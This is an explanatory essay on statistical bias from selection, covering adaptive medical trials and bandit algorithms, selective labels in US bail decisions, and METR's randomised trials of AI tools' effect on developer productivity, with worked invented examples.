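The average observed rate is $\frac12 \times 0 + \frac14 \times 50\% + \frac14 \times 100\% = 37.5\%$. A failure on the first attempt ends the experiment, so no later result can raise the rate, whereas a success leads to a second attempt that on average lowers it. The bias disappears if many doctors pool their counts instead of averaging their rates, because each doctor has on average 0.75 successes in 1.5 attempts, which is 50%.

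As with the urn, the doctor's rule does not affect the likelihood. If treatments' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, those that fail on the first attempt have an average success rate of 1/3, whatever she planned to do next. A Bayesian with that prior also estimates 1/3, and does not use the 37.5% because that figure averages over results that did not occur.

The Michigan urn had the same tendency in a weaker form. After the second baby died, the third had a 25% chance of receiving conventional care, compared with 50% if the second had lived. Wei and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on simple survival rates behave poorly under play-the-winner, while intervals based on likelihood ratios perform well in trials of moderate size.

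### Bandit algorithms

The problem is now common outside medicine because of bandit algorithms, which shift trials towards the option that is doing best. William Thompson proposed an early version for medical treatments in 1933, and websites now use such algorithms to choose which version of a page to show. In 2018 Xinkun Nie and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of these algorithms, the simple average of each option's results underestimates its true value on average. The bias tends to be worst for options that the algorithm gives up on early, so a company may overestimate how much better the winning page is.

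One remedy is to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of being selected, as survey agencies do. The experimenter knows these chances because they wrote the algorithm's rule. Suppose the doctor makes a second attempt with probability 90% after a success and 10% after a failure. The expected simple average is now 40%. Suppose she instead divides the second result by the probability of making that attempt, or counts it as zero if she did not make one, and then averages it with the first result. The expected value of this estimate is exactly 50%. But a success after a failure then counts as ten successes, which gives an estimated success rate of 500%. In the original example, weighting cannot work because the doctor never makes a second attempt after a failure.

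In *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020), Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy showed that the usual normal approximation can fail even in large samples if two options are equally good, because the algorithm may favour either of them by chance. In 2021, Vitor Hadad and colleagues showed how to restore the approximation by combining inverse weighting with a prediction of each result, and giving less weight to observations made when an option had little chance of selection.

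The 2025 review *Demystifying Inference After Adaptive Experiments* by Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus describes this reweighting and two alternatives. One is to work out how the estimate would vary under the actual rule, as Wei did for the urn. The other is to use methods that remain valid at every moment, such as e-values. An e-value remains valid as long as the algorithm's choices depend only on past results, but the intervals are wider than those from a design fixed in advance.

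## Bail decisions, where outcomes are known only for those released

The doctors in the newborn life-support trials wrote down the rule that assigned each baby's treatment, so analysts could allow for it. Judges who decide on bail leave no such rule. After an arrest in the United States, a judge either releases the defendant until the trial or keeps them in jail, often by setting a sum of money (bail) that they cannot pay. The decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to come to court or commit a crime if released. Court records later show what released defendants did, but nobody learns what the detained ones would have done.

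In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem, a "label" being the outcome that a statistical model learns to predict. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a microlending company, whose records showed repayment only for loans that its officers had approved. The people who are released or given loans cannot be assumed to be typical of everyone who came before the judge or loan officer. Wald could infer the damage to the missing bombers from a model of how planes survive hits, but judges try to detain the riskier defendants, so the analyst also has to account for how well judges identify them.

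### What the judge sees and the file omits

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate the recorded facts about a defendant, such as age, charges and criminal history, from facts that only the judge sees, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose the file shows whether a defendant has missed a court date before, and the judge can also see whether relatives have come to the hearing. Both facts affect the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, this is

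$$\text{missed date} \rightarrow \text{release} \leftarrow \text{relatives}, \qquad \text{missed date} \rightarrow \text{failure to appear} \leftarrow \text{relatives}.$$

An analyst who has only the file cannot see the relatives. The table gives invented numbers for 400 defendants.

| Missed a court date before | Relatives at the hearing | Defendants | Number who would fail to appear | Judge's decision |
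|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 100 | 10 | Release |
| No | No | 100 | 30 | Release |
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 30 | Release |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 | Detain |

Among all 400 defendants, 40% of those who have missed a date would fail to appear if released, compared with 20% of the others. Among the 300 whom the judge releases, the figures are 30% and 20%, so a missed date appears to add 10 percentage points of risk when it actually adds 20. If the city adopted a tool based on the released cases and released everybody with a predicted risk below 35%, it would also release the 100 defendants whom the judge detained. The city would expect 30 of them to fail to appear, but 50 would.

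The error arises because the judge's decision links two facts that were unrelated. In the full group, half of the defendants have relatives at the hearing, whether or not they have missed a date. Among those released, everybody with a missed date has relatives there, because a defendant with a bad record needed something else in their favour to be released. Only half of the other released defendants do. This is Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder, so the two conditions can seem to exclude each other among patients even if they are unrelated in the population. In general, two independent causes become related when an analyst looks only at cases that share a common effect. Such an effect is called a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a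 causal diagram.

The distortion can hide a risk completely. If the absence of relatives raised the chance of failure by 40 points instead of 20, the failure rate among released defendants would be 30% whether or not they had missed a date before. An analyst would conclude that a missed date does not matter, although it still adds 20 points to the risk.

If judges used only the file, perhaps with some randomness, the outcomes would be missing at random in Rubin's sense, and the analyst could ignore the selection. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that judges use more than the file. The researchers studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they found all the simple decision trees that predicted the rulings about as well as the best one, then looked for rulings that every tree got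 wrong. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and traced every ruling in the sample to a recording error, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but that were missing from the data.

Weighting each released defendant by the inverse of their chance of release, as a survey agency would, also requires the unrecorded facts, and it fails for defendants whom no judge would release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested filling in a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently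 say no. This substitutes the judges' shared opinion for the missing data, so it cannot reveal a mistake they all make.

### Bounds from a strict judge and a lenient one

Charles Manski's bounds need no assumption about how judges choose. Suppose a strict judge hears 100 cases and releases 40 defendants, of whom 4 fail to appear. If none of the 60 detained defendants would have failed, the failure rate for all 100 would be 4%. If all of them would have failed, it would be 64%. In general,

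$$P(\text{released and fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{would fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{released and fails}) + P(\text{detained}),$$

so the width of the range is the share of defendants whom the judge detains.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 40 | 90 |
| Failed to appear | 4 | 18 |
| Naive estimate for all 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Bounds for all 100 | 4% to 64% | 18% to 28% |

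If the two judges hear comparable cases, the lenient judge's range also applies to the strict judge's defendants, which rules out the naive estimate of 10%. Between 18 and 28 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would fail to appear if she released everyone. Four of those are among the 40 she released, so the other 14 to 24 must be among the 60 she detained, a rate of 23% to 40%. The people she detained were therefore riskier on average than those she released, though at least 36 of the 60 would have come to court.

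None of this follows if the lenient judge hears easier cases. Suppose she works the day shift, when most charges are minor. Her range of 18% to 28% then describes day-shift defendants, and the failure rate for the strict judge's night-shift defendants could still be anywhere from 4% to 64%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody records. (With 100 cases each, they would still differ by luck, so a real study needs far more cases and a margin of error on each bound.)

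New York City assigns bail judges to defendants almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, explain that judges rotate through day and night shifts in each county courthouse and that defendants usually appear shortly after arrest, so police and lawyers can hardly predict which judge will hear a case. Among defendants who came through the same courtroom in the same kind of shift and month, the judge's leniency had little relation to the defendant's record or charges. The method also requires that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by releasing or detaining them. The researchers consider this assumption reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in a case, but they say it is untestable.

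### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a model that gives a single answer instead of a range. One of the problems he had in mind was that wages are visible only for people who have jobs. For bail, suppose a judge's impression of a defendant's riskiness, $V$, follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge releases everybody below a cut-off $c$. Suppose also that the chance of failing to appear is $\mu + bV$, so that it rises in a straight line with the impression. The failure rate among released defendants is then

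$$\mu - b\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)},$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the release rate and $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The fraction, known as the inverse Mills ratio, measures how strongly the judge has selected. It is 0.966 for a judge who releases 40% of defendants, 0.195 for one who releases 90%, and zero for one who releases everybody. The two judges above give two equations:

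$$0.10 = \mu - 0.966\,b, \qquad 0.20 = \mu - 0.195\,b.$$

The solution is $b = 0.13$ and $\mu = 0.225$, so 22.5% of all defendants would fail to appear. Heckman's two-step method extends this to many variables. The analyst first models who gets selected, then adds the inverse Mills ratio as an extra variable in the outcome regression.

The estimate of 22.5% is within the range of 18% to 28%, but the data fit every other figure in that range equally well. The estimate depends on the normal distribution, the straight line, and the assumption that $b$ is the same for both judges, meaning that they are equally good at recognising risk. If the lenient judge recognised risk so well that all ten people she detained would have failed, the true rate would be 28%, but the model would still give 22.5%. With the strict judge alone, the model would have one equation with two unknowns, and overall rates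 of 10%, 20% and 30% would all fit. Estimating the overall rate with this model requires something that changes the chance of release without changing the defendant's behaviour, which here is the change of judge.

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) treats bail as a sample selection problem with a yes-or-no outcome and many variables.

### A simulated replacement for New York's judges

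The best-known study to use differences in leniency between judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained an algorithm on New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. The algorithm combines many decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on release.

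They compared the algorithm with judges by a method called contraction. In the example above, the lenient judge released 90 people, so the outcome is known for each of them. To match the strict judge's 40 releases, the algorithm would jail the 50 of these 90 with the highest predicted risk. If fewer than 4 of the remaining 40 failed to appear, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. The method doesn't require guessing missing outcomes, because the algorithm only adds to the lenient judge's detentions. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judge had detained.

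In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk reduced crime (which here includes failing to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, it reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The second figure depends more on inference about missing outcomes. Judges in this system detained about 27% of defendants, so a 41.9% reduction would leave about 16% in jail. About one in nine of all defendants would be released even though an average judge would have detained them. How they would behave can be inferred only from the cases of more lenient judges or of released defendants with similar files.

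### Measuring discrimination

Arnold and colleagues used leniency to study racial discrimination in the same courts. In their 595,186 cases, judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Some of this 7.2-point gap could reflect different rates of misconduct, which here means failing to appear or a new arrest, rather than discrimination. Comparing defendants with similar criminal records would not show how much of the gap is discrimination, because a record may itself result from discriminatory policing.

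They define discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave in the same way if released. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, but the calculation needs only the average risk for each race. A judge who released everybody would reveal that average. No such judge exists, so they plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. For the two invented judges, a straight line through misconduct rates of 10% at a release rate of 40% and 20% at a release rate of 90% reaches 22% at 100%, close to the answer from Heckman's model.

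Their preferred curve for New York gives an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Whole-sample averages give a rough version of the rest of the calculation.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released, then misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would | 20.4 / 34.6 = 59% | 23.1 / 43.6 = 53% |
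| Release rate among those who would not | 56.3 / 65.4 = 86% | 46.4 / 56.4 = 82% |

Black defendants are less likely to be released in both of the last two rows, by 6 and 4 percentage points. Weighting the two gaps by how common misconduct is gives an average of 4.7 points, about two-thirds of the original 7.2. After adjusting for courtroom and shift, the researchers attributed 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap to discrimination, or 62%. That share was 79% with two other ways of drawing the curve.

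Manski's bounds show how much the result depends on the curve. Using only the average release rates, the risk could be anywhere from 20% to 44% for white defendants and from 23% to 54% for Black defendants. These ranges do not rule out zero discrimination, which would require a risk of 51.6% for Black defendants if the estimate for white defendants is right. The bounds are tighter when calculated from lenient judges. At a release rate of 80%, discrimination is between 2 and 9 points, and at 90% it is between 4 and 7. The finding that there is some discrimination therefore does not depend on extending the curve to 100%.

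By this definition, a judge can discriminate unintentionally. A judge who predicts risk accurately but relies on average differences between the races will release Black defendants less often than white defendants who would behave identically. Arnold and colleagues used another model, with stronger assumptions, and found evidence of both this and racial bias, meaning that judges set a stricter standard for Black defendants.

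### Judges may have other goals

A judge might do worse than the algorithm at preventing missed court dates because she has other goals, such as preventing violence or keeping young people out of jail. Comparing the two only on missed court dates could then make the algorithm look better than it is, an error Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoff bias. They respond that in their simulations every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

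Arnold and colleagues repeated their analysis with other definitions of misconduct. Their estimate of discrimination changed little when they counted only missed court dates, the only risk New York law told judges to consider, or only new arrests. It rose to 6.8 points when they counted only arrests for violent crime. They add that if police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit crimes, arrest data exaggerate those defendants' risk, and true discrimination is higher than estimated.

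These checks cover only the goals that the researchers thought of. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, instead tested whether any goals within a broad class could justify a judge's decisions. Suppose a judge thinks it is especially harmful to wrongly detain young defendants, and that the harm is the same for all young defendants of the same race. If she predicts risk accurately, then whatever private information she has, she will release the young defendants of a given race whose risk is below some cut-off and detain the rest. In every subgroup of these defendants, the failure rate must then be below the cut-off among those she releases and above it among those she detains.

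For example, suppose that 45% of the defendants a judge released from the subgroup with the worst files failed to appear, and that the bounds from lenient judges show that at most 30% of those she detained from the subgroup with the best files would have failed to appear. Her releases imply a cut-off of at least 45%, and her detentions imply one of at most 30%. No single cut-off can satisfy both, so she must be misjudging risk.

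Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases (243,118 in total) and found that at least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes. Those who did treated defendants with low-risk and high-risk files too much alike. A statistical rule did at least as well as their decisions over a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against detention.

The test assumes that a judge's goals depend only on a few recorded facts, such as race and age. Without this assumption, goals that varied from one defendant to the next could justify any pattern of decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't record. If such a circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and also made judges more reluctant to jail them, a judge could fail the test without making a mistake. The test is therefore an incomplete reply,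 though a better one than a list of alternative outcomes. The results also describe the courts before New York changed its bail law in 2019. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out the general method, which can also apply to doctors and managers.

### Testing advice to judges

Courts mostly use prediction tools to advise judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can measure the effect of such advice exactly, even though the outcomes of detained defendants remain unknown.

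Suppose 100 defendants go before judges without the tool, who release 70, of whom 14 fail to appear. Another 100 go before judges with the tool, who release 75, of whom 13 fail to appear. Let $T$ be the number in each group who would fail to appear if everyone were released. Random assignment makes $T$ the same for both groups, apart from chance. The judges without the tool detained 30 people, of whom $T-14$ would have failed to appear, so they needlessly detained the other $30-(T-14) = 44-T$. The judges with the tool needlessly detained $25-(T-13) = 38-T$. Whatever $T$ is, the judges with the tool needlessly detained six fewer people, and one fewer defendant missed court. The calculation assumes that defendants respond to the decision itself and not to how the judge reached it.

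The same trial gives only bounds on the results of a tool that decides alone. If judges detain 30 people and the tool would release 12 of them, anywhere from none to all of those 12 might fail to appear. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups in the trial gives tighter bounds than Lakkaraju's earlier comparison of the tool with the most lenient decision-maker. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness can also only be bounded if judges know more than the file shows. An exact answer requires that outcomes be missing at random given the file, and that every type of defendant have some chance of release.

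A tool that takes over the decisions can also make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who accepts only people who score above a threshold, while the population changes in response to the published model. Nobody below the threshold has any chance of acceptance, and no lenient judge supplies the missing outcomes. Retraining on the accepted cases alone would repeat the naive inference.

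Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review found that risk assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often overrule them. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated reductions assume that judges follow every recommendation the algorithm makes. The review found little evidence on when overruling a tool leads to better decisions and when it leads to worse ones.

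## An experiment whose participants avoided the control condition

A trial can measure how a risk tool affects judges partly because judges cannot turn away the defendants who come before them. Volunteers who dislike one of the conditions can refuse to join, keep some of their work out of the trial, or leave work unfinished. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had all three problems in its second attempt to find out whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers.

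### Tasks first, then a coin toss

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the first trial from February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then assigned each task to "AI allowed", where the developer could use any AI tool or none, or "AI disallowed", where they could not use generative AI. Developers reported the hours they spent on each task, including time for changes after another programmer had reviewed the work, and usually recorded their screens.

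Listing the tasks before the coin toss prevents AI from changing what the researchers compare. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pieces of finished work, and AI can raise both without getting more done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, and still took longer over each task. The quantity of interest is

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

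so a negative value means that AI saves time. The raw averages gave +34%. The AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and after adjusting for this the estimate was +19%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from this result. The projects were old and large, with over a million lines of code on average, and their developers knew them very well, so AI could help them less. The tools also improved quickly, so METR began a second trial in August 2025.

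| | First trial, 16 developers | Second trial, 10 returning developers | Second trial, 47 new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| 95% interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) published these figures in February and warned that they were an unreliable signal. Taken at face value, they suggest that the new tools saved returning developers a fair amount of time and newly recruited developers very little.

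### Why METR distrusted its second trial

By late 2025, many developers were using agents, AI programs that carry out a whole task with little supervision. More of the developers METR approached now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

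The lower pay probably made this worse. If the coin toss had assigned that developer to work without AI, the 18 extra hours would have earned him \$900 at the new rate, compared with \$2,700 at the old one. METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI than before, but the trial can't separate the two explanations because the pay and the tools changed together. The change from +19% to −18% also partly reflects selection, since only 10 of the original 16 developers were willing to come back.

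METR also reported smaller problems. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some developers' work differed in quality between the two conditions, such as when they wrote more tests in one than in the other. Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI.

### Withholding tasks before the coin toss

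The effect of withheld tasks is easy to work out for an invented case. Suppose developers withhold a fifth of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, and AI would have halved the time for it. On the four-fifths that they submit, AI saves 4%. The saving on all their work is then

$$0.8 \times 4\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 13.2\%.$$

The fifth is a guess, because nobody knows what share of the work the developers withheld. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any work.

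In this example, the trial's figure of 4% is correct for the submitted tasks, because the coin toss divides them fairly. But those tasks are only part of the developers' work, and leaving out the rest can change a decision. Suppose an employer pays a developer \$10,000 a month and a tool costs \$800 a month. The tool is worth buying only if it saves more than 8% of the developer's time, so the employer would reject it at 4% and buy it at 13%.

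Collecting more tasks of the same kind would make the 4% estimate more precise but would provide no information about the withheld tasks. If we assume only that AI saves at least as large a share of the time on withheld tasks as on submitted ones, we can bound the saving across all tasks between 4% and 23%, much as we did with the detained defendants. Refusals to join the experiment have the same effect, except that people are missing instead of tasks.

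METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true saving. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they misjudged the average effect by about 40 percentage points, expecting on average that AI would save time when it actually slowed them down. If they were equally wrong about the tasks they withheld, the missing fifth might not differ much from the rest. But it would be hard to be that wrong about a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20.

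Another question is which tasks should count. In May 2026, METR distinguished the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. These can differ a lot, because people take on tasks that AI has made quicker. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. If the developers in the invented example would never have done the withheld tasks by hand, AI gave them extra finished work rather than saving them hours. That work may be worth more or less than the hours it would have taken by hand, so 13% is then the wrong figure for the employer as well.

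### Abandoning tasks after the coin toss

Unfinished tasks bias the comparison in a different way, because the finished tasks in the two conditions may no longer be similar. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take. A developer forecasts four hours for every task, but half take two hours and half take six. With AI allowed, he finishes everything, in an average of four hours. Without AI, he gives up on half of the six-hour tasks, and the tasks he finishes take an average of 3 hours 20 minutes, so AI appears to make him 20% slower.

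If he instead gave up on half of the two-hour tasks, perhaps because they were dull, the average without AI would be 4 hours 40 minutes, and AI would appear to save 14%. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and it is wrong even for the tasks he submitted. One developer in METR's second trial finished none of his AI-disallowed tasks, so his work allows no comparison.

METR's adjustment for difficulty would not help in this example, because the forecasts were all the same. It would help if developers' decisions to give up on tasks depended only on the forecasts, because the missing times would then be missing at random in Rubin's sense, given the forecasts.

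Researchers know how many tasks were abandoned, what each one involved and which condition it was in, so they can look for a pattern or ask the developers to finish them. Becker and colleagues made some of these checks in the first trial. The slowdown was similar among developers who had not accidentally dropped any tasks, and the tasks dropped on purpose did not look unusual. The trial ended with 136 finished tasks in the AI-allowed condition and 110 in the other. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the imbalance is only weak evidence of a problem. Researchers can't run these checks on tasks that developers never listed, and METR learned about those only by asking the developers.

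### Other ways to measure the effect

METR's simplest option is to keep the design and make it more attractive, with shorter trials and perhaps higher pay. This addresses the cause directly, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves. At the original rate, a task that takes 20 hours by hand costs \$3,000 in the AI-disallowed condition and \$300 in the AI-allowed condition if AI cuts it to two hours.

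Another option is to toss the coin once for each developer, who then uses AI for every task or for none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would decline to take part because they might have to work entirely without AI. This design also needs more participants to get a precise answer, because it compares different people instead of one person's own tasks, and some developers are much faster than others.

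Researchers can remove the choice of tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

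Nobody had to work without AI, so people who rely on it had less reason to avoid the experiment. But this means the 1.8 does not measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical target. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects more generally that experiments with assigned tasks cannot show whether developers get more done in their actual work.

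Observational data cover actual work but bring back the problem of selection. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. METR's trials would miss part of this extra work, because they timed the author of the code and not the reviewer. Chen and Stratton's findings depend on the assumption that firms that had not yet adopted the tools show what would have happened to the adopters without them. In February 2026, METR also examined 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with the agent Claude Code, to see whether the transcripts could be used to set an upper limit on the gains.

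Surveys are the cheapest method and probably the least reliable. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well be more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't. METR's own employees, who knew about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

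An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, examines how much anyone should conclude from the first trial alone. It splits the measured effect into three parts: the average effect across all the trials researchers might run, the difference between that average and the effect in this trial's setting, and chance. A single trial provides no evidence about the size of the second part, so the reanalysis estimates it from collections of medical and economic trials. In those collections, differences between settings are typically about three to four times as large as the chance error in METR's result.

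Under this model, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average in early 2025 is between 66% and 79%, and a repeat of the trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. The wide range is a reason to be cautious about applying the 19% to other programmers. But the range comes mostly from trials of other things. The model also treats differences between trials as equally likely to go in either direction, whereas METR had specific reasons to think that the estimate in its second trial was too low.

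### Choosing the next experiment

The best design depends on the decision. A fixed-task trial could be very useful to a company choosing between two models, but not to one considering a ban on AI. The original design measures the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers use it, which is what a manager setting a rule needs to know. In the first trial's screen recordings, developers did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed.

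Decision-makers often combine a new experiment with weaker evidence from elsewhere. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025), in *Learning What to Learn*, study which experiment to run in that case. In their example, a researcher wants to know how a cash-transfer programme would affect schooling if every poor household in rural Kenya received it. She can afford only small trials that each measure part of the answer, and has to take the rest from an earlier programme in Mexico, which may not be a good guide.

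For each possible design, they calculate two ratios. The first is the variance of the final estimate divided by the smallest variance that any design could achieve. The second is the worst-case squared bias from the outside evidence divided by the smallest value that any design could achieve. They recommend the design that minimizes the larger ratio, which usually means making the two about equal. The researcher doesn't need to know how biased the outside evidence is, because the size of the bias appears in both the numerator and denominator of the second ratio and cancels.

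In the invented example of withheld tasks, submitted tasks are four-fifths of the work. The interval for new developers is 24 points wide, so submitted tasks contribute about 19 points of uncertainty to the overall saving. The withheld fifth contributes 20 points if AI could save anything from none to all of the time on it. Adding more ordinary tasks would reduce only the uncertainty from submitted tasks. A small, well-paid trial on the kind of task that developers hold back could therefore be a better use of the money.

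### When a representative sample leads to worse decisions

The obvious lesson of METR's second trial, that a sample should resemble the population the decision concerns, is good advice for a large trial. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) prove in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* that it can be bad advice for a small one. They consider a pilot trial that leads to a larger trial only if its result is statistically significant. People then adopt the treatment only if the larger trial's result is also significant. The aim is to maximize the expected improvement in the whole population.

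Suppose half of all pupils are in promising schools, where a teaching programme is likely to work well, and half are in other schools. Programme A raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations in the promising schools and 0.1 in the others, so it is worth adopting. Programme B raises them by 0.2 in the promising schools but lowers them by 0.4 in the others, so it does harm overall. The table shows each programme's chance of passing a pilot that uses a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

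| Pilot | Programme A (good overall) | Programme B (harmful overall) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pupils, promising schools only | 32% | 17% |
| 100 pupils, representative | 17% | 1% |
| 2,500 pupils, promising schools only | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 pupils, representative | 100% | 0% |

With 2,500 pupils, the representative pilot makes almost no mistakes, while the pilot that samples only promising schools passes a harmful programme every time. With 100 pupils, chance error is so large that the good programme fails the representative pilot five times out of six. Sampling only the promising schools nearly doubles the good programme's chance of passing. The harmful one, Programme B, also passes more often, but it would almost certainly fail the large representative trial that comes next. Without that second trial, the case for the narrow pilot would be much weaker.

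Li and colleagues show that, below some budget, the best pilot always samples a single type of unit. Under common assumptions, and if the follow-up trial is representative, it is the type with the highest value of

$$\frac{w \times \text{expected effect for the type} + \text{covariance of its effect with the population's}}{\sqrt{\text{cost of recruiting one unit}}},$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. If the effect is likely to be much the same everywhere, this picks the cheapest type, which is the convenience sample that critics of small trials complain about.

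To see whether such budgets are realistic, they simulated a pilot for a large American trial that taught 14- and 15-year-olds that ability can grow. Sampling only the most promising schools was best when the pilot had fewer than 323 students. A representative sample did better above 823 students and was close to the best possible design above about 2,000. Real pilots fall on both sides of these limits. The figures depend on the designer's prior beliefs about the effect, and the argument depends on the significance test. Li and colleagues do not defend that test as a way to make decisions, and leave open what would happen if the people in charge adjusted the pilot's result to fit the population.

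METR's second trial was selected in the opposite direction, since the missing tasks were those on which developers expected AI to help most. This selection is harmful for a company that uses small pilots to screen tools, because it makes a useful tool less likely to pass. It would do less harm to somebody who wanted a cautious minimum estimate of AI's benefit. If the trial had found a large and clear time saving even without those tasks, it would have been strong evidence that AI helps.

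### When somebody else will act on the result

Researchers like METR's seldom make the decisions that their results affect. The standard theory of experimental design assumes that the experimenter also chooses the action, and under that assumption more information never makes the expected outcome worse. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) show that more information can make the expected outcome worse if someone else acts on the data by a different rule.

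For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a coding tool helps. Buying it would gain a company \$1 million if it helps and cost \$4 million if it does not, so the researcher would buy only if the chance exceeded 80%. The manager who decides is less careful and buys whenever the chance exceeds 40%. Without a trial, the manager does not buy, and the company loses nothing. A small trial would raise the chance to 50% or lower it to 10%, with equal probability. At 50% the manager buys, with an expected loss of \$1.5 million, so the trial costs the company \$750,000 on average. A trial large enough to show for certain whether the tool helps would gain the company \$300,000 on average.

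Iqbal and Rainforth call the experimenter's expected loss under the other person's rule the usage risk. It is the sum of the loss that would remain if the experimenter made the decision and the extra loss caused by the other person's rule. For rules that depend only on the current probabilities, they prove that more information never hurts if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. In the example, the expected loss is zero at 10% and at 30% but \$1.5 million at 50%, so at 30% the graph is below the line between the other two points.

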